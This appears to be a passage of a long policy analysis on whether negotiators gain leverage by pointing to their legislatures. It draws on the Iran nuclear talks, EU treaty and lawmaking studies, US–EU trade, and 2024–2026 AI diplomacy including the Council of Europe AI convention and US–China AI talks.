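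In June 2015 Iran's parliament, the Majlis, considered a bill that would bar inspectors from military sites and reject limits on nuclear research. Iranian negotiators could have cited the bill as a domestic constraint, much as the Americans could cite the Review Act. But the Majlis still accepted the authority of the Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior officials, as a BBC Persian journalist cited by EA WorldView pointed out. The Americans therefore had good reason to treat the bill as posturing, and an Iranian negotiator in July could more plausibly have cited Khamenei as the constraint.

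The Fletcher Forum's *The Noise After Defeat* argues that Zarif did use his tied hands as leverage, and that this won him concessions on the UN arms embargo even though he raised the issue at the last minute. The article presents this as a belief and cites no testimony from anyone at the talks. Russia and China, which sold weapons and had a say in the embargo, may also have helped him.

The Majlis had a clearer role in the text of the deal. Iran promised to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access, "provisionally" at first. It would seek ratification by the Majlis after eight years, when the American president would ask Congress to end the sanctions statutes. Each government thus put off asking its legislature for a permanent commitment until the other was due to do the same. Rouhani later proposed using the two legislatures as guarantors. In a remark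 quoted by Crisis Group, he said the Majlis could ratify the protocol immediately if Congress approved the JCPOA and lifted all sanctions permanently.

### How Congress raised the demands and lowered the offer

Congress strengthened the American position mainly through the sanctions it had already passed. These helped push Iran's economy into recession, which contributed to Rouhani's election in 2013. The waiver rules probably also helped Obama's team resist immediate and permanent sanctions relief. But the Americans gave way on enrichment, the most important issue. Israel and its allies in Congress wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether. Hurst concludes that Obama accepted enrichment because he thought Iran would never give it up and feared that the alternative was war. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the Schelling conjecture, since a hostile legislature did not win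 the term it cared about most.

Congress made American sanctions relief less valuable even while Obama was honoring the deal. A foreign company that invested $100 million in Iran and earned $30 million a year for five years would make a profit of $50 million. If sanctions returned after two years and it had to leave, it would lose $40 million. If both outcomes were equally likely, its expected profit would be only $5 million, and it would do better to take a safe $10 million elsewhere. Iran would then lose the investment even though no president had yet broken a promise. Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) notes that many companies did stay away after 2015, partly because they feared that sanctions would return.

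A government that receives relief on these terms has reason to offer concessions that it can take back. Provisional application of the Additional Protocol fits this logic, as does Iran's insistence on keeping the ability to enrich. After the United States left the deal, Iran enriched uranium to much higher levels. But some of its concessions were permanent, such as filling the reactor core with concrete, and it would have wanted to keep enriching whatever Congress did. So it is hard to say how much more Iran would have given up in exchange for a repeal of the statutes.

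Even repeal by Congress would not have fully guaranteed sanctions relief, because a president could still use emergency powers to impose new sanctions. President Donald Trump used these powers when he restored sanctions in August 2018, relying on a national emergency that President Clinton had declared in 1995.

### Was it an honest warning?

American references to Congress reflected a real constraint, not a bargaining trick. Congress had passed sanctions bills by veto-proof majorities before Obama took office and did so again in 2010, when Democrats controlled both houses. The 47 senators were sincere when they wrote that a president could leave the deal, and on May 8, 2018, Trump left it without a vote in Congress, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Their letter turned out to be a better guide for Iranian officials than Zarif's public dismissal of it.

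If anything, Obama's negotiators warned the Iranians too little. When the Iranians asked about the 2016 election, Sherman could truthfully have said that she could not promise anything beyond January 2017, but she answered with a question about Iran. Her question was fair, but it did not help the Iranians judge the risk.

Michael Singh thought the administration should have sought a deal with support in both American parties. Such a deal would have been more durable, but there may well have been none that both Tehran and two-thirds of the Senate would accept. Many Republicans wanted Iran to give up enrichment, which Iran had refused to do under heavy sanctions. If no such deal was possible, Obama had to choose between a fragile agreement and none.

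### The guarantees Iran wanted in 2021 and 2022

When President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iran wanted assurance that the United States would not leave again. Biden could not bind his successor, and Congress would not do it for him. In March 2022, 49 of the 50 Republican senators told him that an agreement without broad congressional support would not survive. They also went beyond Cotton's letter, which had warned of what a future president could do, and promised that they themselves would work to reverse an agreement that fell short of their demands on missiles and terrorism (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Congress Warns Biden of Making 'Concessions' to Iran*).

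Biden could have promised more about his own conduct. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that he would not commit to keeping sanctions lifted even if Iran returned to full compliance. Iranian and some European officials suspected that he wanted to keep the threat of sanctions as leverage for a longer deal. His refusal made it harder for the Iranians to tell whether he was unable or unwilling to make a given promise.

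Arab News reported that the American envoy, Robert Malley, told senators the talks would probably fail and blamed "excessive Iranian demands". He probably meant Iran's request that the United States take the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's elite military force, off a terrorism blacklist. Biden rejected the request, and many in Congress bitterly opposed it. So the missing guarantee was one cause of the failure, but it is unclear whether a guarantee would have been enough.

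### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration negotiated with Iran in early 2025 and again in early 2026. Israeli and American attacks ended both rounds. After a ceasefire in April 2026, the two governments signed a memorandum in June that declared the war over and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal.

This time American negotiators played down the need for Congress. The memorandum promised the eventual end of "all types of sanctions", which the president could not deliver alone. Senators of both parties said the Review Act required the administration to submit any final nuclear deal to Congress for review. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought Congress would have to vote on the deal if the administration wanted more than "a political agreement" (Roll Call, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*, 2026). Trump said he was willing to send the memorandum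 to Congress. Two days later Vice President JD Vance said the administration did not think it needed approval and could lift some sanctions temporarily without it.

On June 22, the Treasury authorized Iranian oil sales for about two months. After fighting resumed, it revoked the authorization on July 7 without any involvement from Congress. The next day, Trump said that as far as he was concerned the memorandum was "over".

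Iran's parliament has been more visible than in 2015. Its speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, was expected to join the delegation to the April talks (Democratic Majority for Israel, 2026). In October Abbas Araghchi, now foreign minister, had to defend his diplomacy after an impeachment motion (The National, *Under-pressure Araghchi defends Iran's war diplomacy*, 2026). These events could have made a claim that parliament constrained Iran's negotiators more believable, but Araghchi has not relied on one in his recent public statements. In December he said that Iran did not trust the United States, and that Washington could earn its trust by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking steps to build confidence first (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026). Iranian negotiators had asked Sherman in 2015 whether the next president would keep the deal, but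 by 2026 the United States had twice attacked Iran during negotiations, and they had to ask whether the current president would keep one.

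## What statistical studies and experiments have found

In the five historical cases, nobody can know what the same negotiators would have won without a legislature behind them. Researchers have therefore compared many negotiations, or many governments in the same negotiation, to see whether governments that were more constrained at home did better. Most of the statistical evidence comes from the European Union (EU), where governments' positions are well documented. Constrained governments seem to have had an advantage in EU treaty talks, but domestic constraints explain little about outcomes in everyday EU lawmaking.

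### Do leaders tie their own hands?

*Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 book that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, applied the two-level game to a series of international negotiations. In the conclusion, Evans judged that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that the tactic usually failed when they tried it. Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, wrote that the book's cases "hardly find any general empirical support" for Putnam's simple hypothesis. They thought one reason might be that the theory predicts gains in some circumstances and losses in others.

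Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, makes a similar argument about threats of war. Reiter argues that leaders avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that they make flexible commitments instead. Schelling and others had explained much of American Cold War policy as deliberate hand-tying. In their account, the United States signed alliance treaties to put its reputation at stake, and stationed small forces abroad as "tripwires" whose deaths would draw it into a war.

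Treaty negotiators may be more willing to tie their hands than leaders who risk nuclear war, because losing an agreement is usually much less frightening. Evans and Reiter were also writing about constraints that leaders choose, and a president does not choose the Senate's two-thirds rule. Their findings therefore count mostly against stirring up one's own members, as Schelling's union leaders do, and less against pointing to a vote that has to happen anyway.

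Survey experiments have tested whether the public would punish a leader for backing down from a threat. In an experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's response to one country's invasion of another. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then didn't than of one who stayed out from the start. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported in 2012 that the penalty shrank when the president said new information had changed his mind. In 2016, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that some of the disapproval was for making the threat at all, so earlier experiments may have overstated how much people mind inconsistency.

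These results suggest that public promises constrain leaders, but only weakly. They also suggest that a foreign government seeking a concession could weaken the constraint further by offering a new fact or proposal that lets the leader explain a change of position at home, much as Schelling advised. But the experiments asked about the use of force, and people might view a compromise over inspections or tariffs differently.

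### Parliaments and the Amsterdam Treaty

The EU's governments revise its founding treaties by unanimous agreement, and each country then has to ratify the result. Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, so governments were cautious when they negotiated the next revision, concluded at Amsterdam in 1997. Preparatory meetings had produced an ambitious draft, and the 15 governments negotiated mainly by removing provisions from it.

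Hug and König scored the governments' positions on 79 issues, using information that European Parliament staff had collected before the final talks. A score of 0 usually meant keeping the status quo, and 1 meant more European integration. The final treaty changed the status quo on 40 of the 79 issues.

To measure the domestic constraint, Hug and König identified the party that held the deciding votes in each parliament under that country's ratification rule. Denmark, for example, required either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum. Hug and König estimated each party's views from an opinion poll of its sympathizers. If fewer than half of the deciding party's sympathizers favored European action in an area, such as employment or the environment, they counted the parliament as preferring the status quo in that area.

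They then measured each government's gain as how much closer the final treaty was to its position than the draft had been. An issue that moved all the way from the opposite extreme to the government's position counted as one point. Denmark gained 31.5 points and Germany 14.75, although their overall preferences were fairly similar.

On average, a government gained about 5.7 points for each area in which only its parliament preferred the status quo, 5.9 for each in which only the government did, and 11.6 for each in which both did. The last figure is almost exactly the sum of the other two, so a parliament's objection added about as many points whether or not the government shared it. This is good evidence that parliaments mattered in their own right, but with only 15 governments the estimates are rough. The usual 95 percent range for the 5.7 points is about 1 to 10.

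Which governments count as winners also depends heavily on the starting point. The governments were cutting down an ambitious draft, so a government that disliked the draft gained whenever anything was removed. Hug and König also report how much closer the treaty was than the status quo to each government's position, and this measure gives a very different list of winners.

| Government | Gain compared with the draft | Gain compared with the status quo |
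|---|---|---|
| Belgium | −8.25 | 28.75 |
| Italy | −6.75 | 23.25 |
| Germany | 14.75 | 4.25 |
| Denmark | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| United Kingdom | 28.25 | 1.25 |

Britain was very successful at removing provisions it disliked from the draft, but it valued the final treaty little more than having none. Belgium lost much of what it had hoped for but still gained more from the treaty than any other government. The Schelling conjecture concerns a third comparison, between what a government got and what it would have got without its parliament, which cannot be read directly from a table of positions.

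König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, studied the same conference and added about 170 issues concerning EU institutions and procedures. They used a Rubinstein bargaining model and assumed that a government with more domestic constraints can wait longer for a deal. Finland's parliament preferred the status quo in five of six policy areas, so they gave Finland a discount factor of 5/6, or 0.83. They gave the European Parliament a discount factor of zero because it has no parliament of its own to satisfy. Even if the European Parliament makes the first offer, Finland gets 83 percent of the distance between their positions.

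On policy issues, this version came closest to the real treaty. It missed by 0.70 on the study's scale, compared with 1.24 for a model in which the European Parliament makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without domestic constraints. On institutional issues, the best prediction using constraints missed by 1.09, slightly worse than the 1.01 for the take-it-or-leave-it model. The study therefore supports a role for constraints only on policy issues. That support also depends on König and Slapin's untested assumption that more constrained governments are more patient. A government with a hostile parliament might be in more of a hurry, for example if it expects to lose the next election.

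Another comparison covered governments that favored integration in an area where their parliaments did not. This division seemed to help if the government was only moderately in favor. Denmark and Austria fit this description on policy issues, and both ended up close to the treaty. The French and Italian governments were much keener on integration and ended up relatively far from the treaty. This pattern resembles Humphreys's argument that a ratifier helps when she is a tougher version of the negotiator and hurts when she wants something else. However, the finding rests on a handful of governments, and Sweden did well when the pattern implied it would not.

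On both sets of issues, the final treaty was closer to Denmark's preferences than to any other country's. König and Slapin again offered a simpler explanation, which was that every other government knew about Denmark's five-sixths rule and remembered that its voters had rejected Maastricht.

### Referendums on the EU constitution

In 2003 and 2004, 25 governments negotiated a constitution for the EU. *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process* (Hug and Schulz 2007) examines whether governments that had to put it to a popular vote got better terms. Nine countries either required a referendum or had announced one before the talks ended. France announced its referendum afterward, so it could not have used the vote as leverage.

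Hug and Schulz focused on six issues that changed in the last phase of the talks, when most of the announcements came. Countries with a referendum gained 1.11 points on average and the others 0.94, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. On issues that experts considered vital to a particular government, the referendum countries did slightly worse than the others.

A referendum is only a believable threat if voters might say no, so Hug and Schulz also took account of public opinion. Governments with more skeptical voters gained clearly more in the referendum countries, but voters' opinions made little difference in the rest. This matches Schelling's argument and implies that calling a referendum in a country that likes the treaty may even hurt the government's bargaining position.

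The result is less solid than it looks. The theory depends on skeptical voters helping referendum countries more than they helped the others, but the estimated difference was 16.2, with a standard error of 17.8, so it could easily be zero. The difference was stronger in one version of the analysis that treated each issue separately and allowed for the likely result in parliament. On vital issues, skeptical voters seemed to help governments whether or not they had called a referendum. When Hug and Schulz instead measured how far the whole text had moved toward each government in the final phase, the pattern reversed. They attribute this to the draft and final texts being almost indistinguishable on that measure.

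Most of these referendums were also optional. If governments called them where they already expected trouble at home or intended to bargain hard, the referendum may be a sign of a tough position rather than the cause of a good result. Hug and Schulz acknowledge that they cannot say why governments called the referendums.

The referendums did show that the threat was real. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005. The study had scored gains, including the Dutch government's, in a text that never took effect.

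### Everyday EU laws

Treaty conferences are rare, but the EU's Council of Ministers, where national governments negotiate legislation, makes many decisions every year. *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, compares models of bargaining using 162 disputed issues raised by 66 legislative proposals from around 1999 and 2000. Researchers had interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials, and placed every government's position and the final decision on a scale from 0 to 100.

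Their benchmark was the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It predicts the outcome that maximizes the product of all the parties' gains over having no deal. If two people with equal stakes divide 100, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 and a 60–40 split gives 2,400, so the model predicts an even split. In its basic form, the model uses only the parties' preferences.

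Schneider and colleagues then added different kinds of bargaining power to see whether the predictions improved. The two-level version gave more weight to governments whose parliaments had a strong EU affairs committee with views different from the government's. Other versions accounted for each country's voting power or how much each government cared about an issue. They also compared all the predictions with a simple guess that the outcome would be the middle position.

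| Prediction based on | Average error (points out of 100) | Share within 10 points of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle position | 27.2 | 39% |
| Plain Nash model | 21.0 | 43% |
| Nash model with domestic constraints | 22.9 | 39% |
| Nash model with voting power | 25.5 | 46% |
| Nash model with importance of the issue | 19.5 | 45% |

Adding domestic constraints made the predictions slightly worse. The model that did best on average assumed that governments that care most about an issue concede more to get a settlement. That fits the suspicion that George W. Bush gave India good terms because he was eager for an agreement.

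An earlier study, *Nash versus Schelling?* (Bailer and Schneider, 2006), found that two-level models "do not predict much better" than standard ones. The best of them combined the formal powers of domestic institutions with differences in ideology. Models that relied on ideology alone, or on whether negotiators had made threats, did poorly.

Bailer and Schneider describe a dispute over chocolate that may help explain why. Under pressure from their chocolate makers, Belgium and France held up for years a law that would let manufacturers replace some cocoa butter with other vegetable fats. The EU eventually allowed the fats, and the European Parliament added a condition that they come from developing countries. The constraint brought a long delay and a modest concession. A study that scored only the final text would miss the delay, which may have been valuable to the chocolate makers.

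The contrast with Amsterdam probably arises because national parliaments ratify EU treaties but not ordinary EU laws. One parliament's refusal can stop a treaty for everyone. With an ordinary law, a committee can question a minister, and in some countries tell her how to vote, but it cannot reject the law once the Council has adopted it. If this is the reason, the weak results for ordinary laws are little evidence against citing a legislature that has a veto. They do suggest that domestic criticism without a veto gives a negotiator little leverage.

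### Trade talks between the United States and Europe

Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, studied two partners of roughly equal economic weight, so that size could not explain who won. They argue that Europe often did well because its negotiators had to satisfy the member governments, which left them less room to concede. Their main case is the agricultural talks in the Uruguay Round of world trade negotiations (1986–1993).

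Some of the cited history fits this argument better than it fits an explanation based on size. Meunier found in earlier research that the Kennedy Round of the 1960s clearly favored the European Common Market, which then had only six members and depended on American military protection. The Uruguay Round, when Europe was larger and richer, ended more evenly. If economic and military strength decided such talks, Europe should have done worse in the 1960s than it did later.

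But Clark and colleagues also cite results that point the other way. The United States had more success in a 1986 dispute with Europe over animal feed than in one with Brazil over computers. And in 91 cases between 1974 and 1994 in which it threatened trade retaliation under Section 301 of US trade law, its success rate rose over time, especially in cases involving Europe. If having to satisfy many governments were always an advantage, winning concessions from Europe should have become harder as it took in more members.

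The theoretical argument that a domestic veto brings better terms assumes that negotiators split the remaining range of possible terms down the middle and that the veto does not change the chance of reaching an agreement. The main danger is that the veto does change that chance, as it often does in practice.

### Why the results are hard to interpret

A government with a tough parliament often has tough views of its own. In most European countries the cabinet comes from the parliamentary majority, so the two tend to agree. When such a government wins a concession, the other side may have feared that parliament would reject the deal, or may have believed that the government meant what it said. Hug and König come closest to separating these explanations, because they compare areas where government and parliament disagree. Even there, the positions a government brings to the talks may already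 reflect what it thinks its parliament will accept.

Governments can also get what they want through luck. Schneider and colleagues draw on the political theorist Brian Barry's distinction between power, which is changing an outcome, and luck, which is wanting what was going to happen anyway. Denmark's closeness to the Amsterdam Treaty could reflect either. Researchers also usually score the positions that governments state, so a government that exaggerates its demands will look less successful than it was. If it would be happy with 60, asks for 80 and gets 60, researchers will record it as falling 20 short.

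Talks that collapse create a more serious bias because they leave no terms to score. Suppose 100 constrained negotiators reach 70 agreements with an average share of 60, and 100 unconstrained ones reach 95 agreements with an average share of 50. A researcher who studies only the agreements will find that the constraint adds 10 points. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, the constrained group averages 42 and the unconstrained group 47.5, so the constraint lowered the average result. The Amsterdam figures have a mild form of this problem. All 15 countries ratified the treaty, so the figures show only how the gains from a successful negotiation were divided and cannot be used to estimate how much the constraints added to the risk of failure.

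Bargaining in the EU is also unusually cooperative. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, in *Evidence with insight*, reviewed a larger set of models tested on the same 66 proposals. They found that governments generally look for a solution everyone can accept, even when the rules let a majority impose one, because each expects to need the others' help later. A model built around threats did much worse than models built around compromise. A tactic that depends on one side believing the other will walk away may therefore matter less in the EU than between rivals.

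Rivals also know less about each other's politics than EU governments do. Hug and König assumed that all 15 governments understood equally well what each parliament would ratify, which was reasonable for neighbors who had circulated drafts widely and negotiated together for years. Even in the EU this knowledge had limits, as when Irish voters rejected the next treaty in 2001. In the test-ban talks, Khrushchev thought three inspections would satisfy the Senate, and he had no comparable process for learning otherwise. None of the statistical studies covers adversaries bargaining over weapons, where a mistake about the other side's legislature is more likely and more serious.

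## Legislatures in AI negotiations up to December 2026

Negotiators on AI have so far made little use of their legislatures as leverage, at least in public. Governments have completed one binding convention on AI, the United States has pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In each case, a negotiator could have warned that a legislature would reject a particular term. The closest example seems to be a letter from American trade associations, which were lobbying their own government.

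### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In 2022 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, set up a committee to draft a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States took part as an observer without a vote, but according to GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, the Americans and the European Commission dominated the discussions.

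The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign an AI convention that applied to private companies. They wanted it to cover public bodies and let each country decide whether to include its companies. The European Commission opposed this, citing concerns about human rights in the private sector (Digital Watch, *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*).

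Under the American proposal, the convention would not cover a country's companies unless its government chose to include them. If the convention had covered companies by default, a government that wanted to exempt them would have had to announce the exemption and defend it at home.

The American side's leverage came from its ability to stay out of the convention. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* pointed out that the United States, Canada and Japan could not vote on the text, but that the convention would have been weaker without their signatures. The threat to stay out did not depend on Congress, because a president can decline to sign a treaty whatever the Senate thinks. The Europeans could therefore take the threat seriously without guessing how senators would vote.

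Three technology industry groups cited Congress when they urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding standards for companies. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), they wrote that American lawmakers were still debating their own rules for AI, and had held dozens of hearings and introduced hundreds of bills. SIIA, a software industry association, sent the letter with the Chamber of Progress and Developers Alliance to counter one from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which opposed exempting companies.

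The industry groups argued only that Congress had not yet made up its mind, whereas American negotiators in 1977 had told Panama which payments Congress would refuse. Congress's indecision is a reason to leave a treaty's text open, but it does not support any particular rule, because Congress might later have wanted the convention to cover companies. Critics of the exemption noted in Tech Policy Press' *Time for an international treaty on artificial intelligence* that President Joe Biden had himself called on Congress to regulate AI. There is little public sign that his negotiators repeated the industry's argument to the Europeans.

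Both sides compromised in the final text. The convention applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Signatories must also address the risks that other private actors create, but the American Society of International Law notes that they have discretion over how to do so. They can either apply the convention's obligations to those actors or take other measures.

Declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, show governments using both options for private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", the kind of flexibility the United States had wanted.

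The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members are national legislators, unanimously adopted an opinion that the text's treatment of companies "creates a significant loophole" (PACE). Member governments could adopt the text despite the opinion, so the Assembly's criticism gave the Commission little leverage, much like a national parliament's criticism of an ordinary EU law.

The European Parliament had more power, because the EU could not join the convention without its consent. The Commission could have told the Americans that the Parliament would reject a text that was soft on companies, but the Parliament went on to approve the flexible text by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The EU ratified the convention on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

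In October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member countries, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth (Council of Europe). The EU is not a member country, so it counts only toward the total of five.

All five governments that threatened to stay out have signed. None has ratified the convention or declared how it will treat its companies. The Commission gave up uniform coverage of companies to get those signatures, which do not yet oblige anyone to carry out the convention. The flexible clause may make American ratification easier, because it would not force Congress to regulate companies in a way it had not chosen, though no president seems to consider ratification urgent.

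### American pressure on EU digital rules

The EU's laws on AI, online platforms and digital markets apply to American companies, and President Trump's administration has attacked them as barriers to trade. The European Commission could justify refusing to change these laws by pointing out that it can only propose amendments, which the European Parliament and the member governments then have to adopt. In public, however, it mostly argued that Europe had a sovereign right to make its own rules.

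In a joint trade statement on August 21, 2025, the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large internet companies pay telecom operators for carrying their traffic. But the statement did not require any change to the AI Act or the EU's platform laws.

The same document suggests that the need for a vote in the Parliament was not what held the Commission back. In it, the EU promised to work on easing its sustainability rules for companies, even though the Parliament had to vote on those changes too.

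The Parliament had a veto over the tariff cuts on American industrial goods that the EU had promised in the trade deal. In January 2026 it suspended work on them after Trump threatened new tariffs on European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. American officials could see that the Parliament was willing to hold up an agreement, but the dispute had nothing to do with AI.

In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminum tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. Days earlier, the Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament and the member governments agreed to a delay, and the amendment took effect in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems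 to December 2027 and August 2028.

European companies had also lobbied for a delay, so it is hard to say how much of this one was a response to Washington. Either way, the Commission would now have trouble claiming that the Parliament will not accept a looser AI Act.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to their reliance on generalist officials rather than agencies with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models.

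Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would begin talking and draw up a protocol to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors (ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*). China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the United States did not issue a matching statement at first, as Asia Society noted. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said Trump had "reached consensus" with Xi on several issues. A consensus between presidents is a political understanding, so the Senate had no treaty to consider.

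The presidents went further when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The announcement did not define an incident. It was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

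Each government issued its own statement on the results. China's was a single page with few details, Huizhong Wu of the Associated Press noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human control of military AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second promise is narrower and might allow an autonomous drone to choose its own target in a small engagement.

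China's account was less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military commitment. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

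None of these steps needed a vote in Congress. A president can hold talks, open a communication channel and decide how the armed forces use AI under existing powers, and nothing announced so far appears to require new money or a change in the law. If an American negotiator had said that Congress would not accept a broader incident channel, the Chinese could have replied that there was no plan to submit it to Congress. Xi had even less basis for citing his own legislature, because the Communist Party controls it.

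The promises were also too vague for negotiators to gain much by citing the legislature. A negotiator cannot easily say that senators will accept one definition of an AI incident and reject another when neither government has proposed a definition.

The administration also presented its negotiating limits as its own choices. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance".

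Like Truman's public endorsement of the Baruch Plan, such statements make it hard to blame the legislature for a refusal. Bessent may have mentioned Congress in private, but no account published so far suggests he did.

Congress would matter more if the American and Chinese governments wanted binding rules for AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but they can decline. Promising China that every American developer would submit to testing would therefore probably require a new law. Asia Society expects the talks to produce technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures over at least the next year or two, rather than a single treaty. If so, American negotiators may not need Congress for some time.

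### What Congress has signaled

An American negotiator who wanted to cite Congress could find members asking for quite different things. On September 23, the day before the Washington summit, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. They wanted the two governments to work out how to verify compliance, and compared the task to nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. Five days earlier, a group of House Democrats had written to call for sustained dialogue on AI risks.

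The emphasis on verification would be the most useful part of the senators' letter in a negotiation. An American negotiator could show the letter to Chinese officials and say that a pact without inspections would lose even the senators who most wanted a pact. But the 17 signatories are only half of the 34 senators needed to block a treaty and 50 short of the 67 needed to approve one. All of them belong to the opposition party.

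The letter would have been awkward for Trump to use in any case. In Humphreys's model, a ratifier helps a negotiator when it shares his goals but is harder to satisfy, and these senators wanted rules that Trump opposed.

Other members were more concerned with what China might get. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. His demand is compatible with Van Hollen's, since the United States could withhold chips and still agree on testing rules. But China objects to the chip controls and may want them relaxed in return for safety commitments. If so, Schumer's position would make the pact his colleagues want harder to negotiate.

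Several bills would have given a negotiator a firmer legislative constraint to cite. In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China, but Congress left it out of the final law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block individual chip sales, as it can already do with arms sales.

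A bill that has not passed does not bind a president, and the Chinese have seen Trump act against what many in Congress wanted. In December 2025, days after the GAIN AI Act dropped out of the defense bill, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license in November 2026, according to AsiaOne. Bessent attributed this limit to the "very firm line" Trump had taken, and the Commerce Department tightened other restrictions that week without a vote in Congress. Chinese negotiators who want better chips therefore have good reason to think the decision is Trump's.

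Congress might also restrict Chinese AI models in the United States. In July, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that two House committees were investigating the models' security risks. Some state attorneys general were urging Congress to ban the models from government devices, citing the restrictions on TikTok as a precedent.

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. They called this use a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report came out the day after the Shenzhen summit, too late to be used there. But a negotiator at a later meeting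 could say that Congress is likely to shut Chinese models out unless China agrees to safety testing. MacCarthy suggests the United States could accept Chinese models that pass such tests.

The TikTok precedent would weaken that warning. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law in 2025 while he negotiated a sale. The threat of a ban probably helped him get the sale, but the delays showed that a president could put off a deadline set by Congress. Schelling's tariff negotiators were in a stronger position because everyone could see that they had no such discretion.

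Polls might support a claim that Americans want limits on AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of American adults thought so, including majorities of both parties. A Quinnipiac poll that September found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But a Chinese negotiator could not tell from general concern about AI which terms American voters would reject.

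## What an AI negotiator could gain by citing a legislature, and the cost in trust

The AI talks of 2026 have produced few terms specific enough for a negotiator to say that her legislature would refuse them. A yearly quota of inspections of large data centers would be specific enough. Companies train and run advanced AI models there, so a government that doubted another's promises about AI would want to send inspectors.

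### Nine inspections, eleven or none

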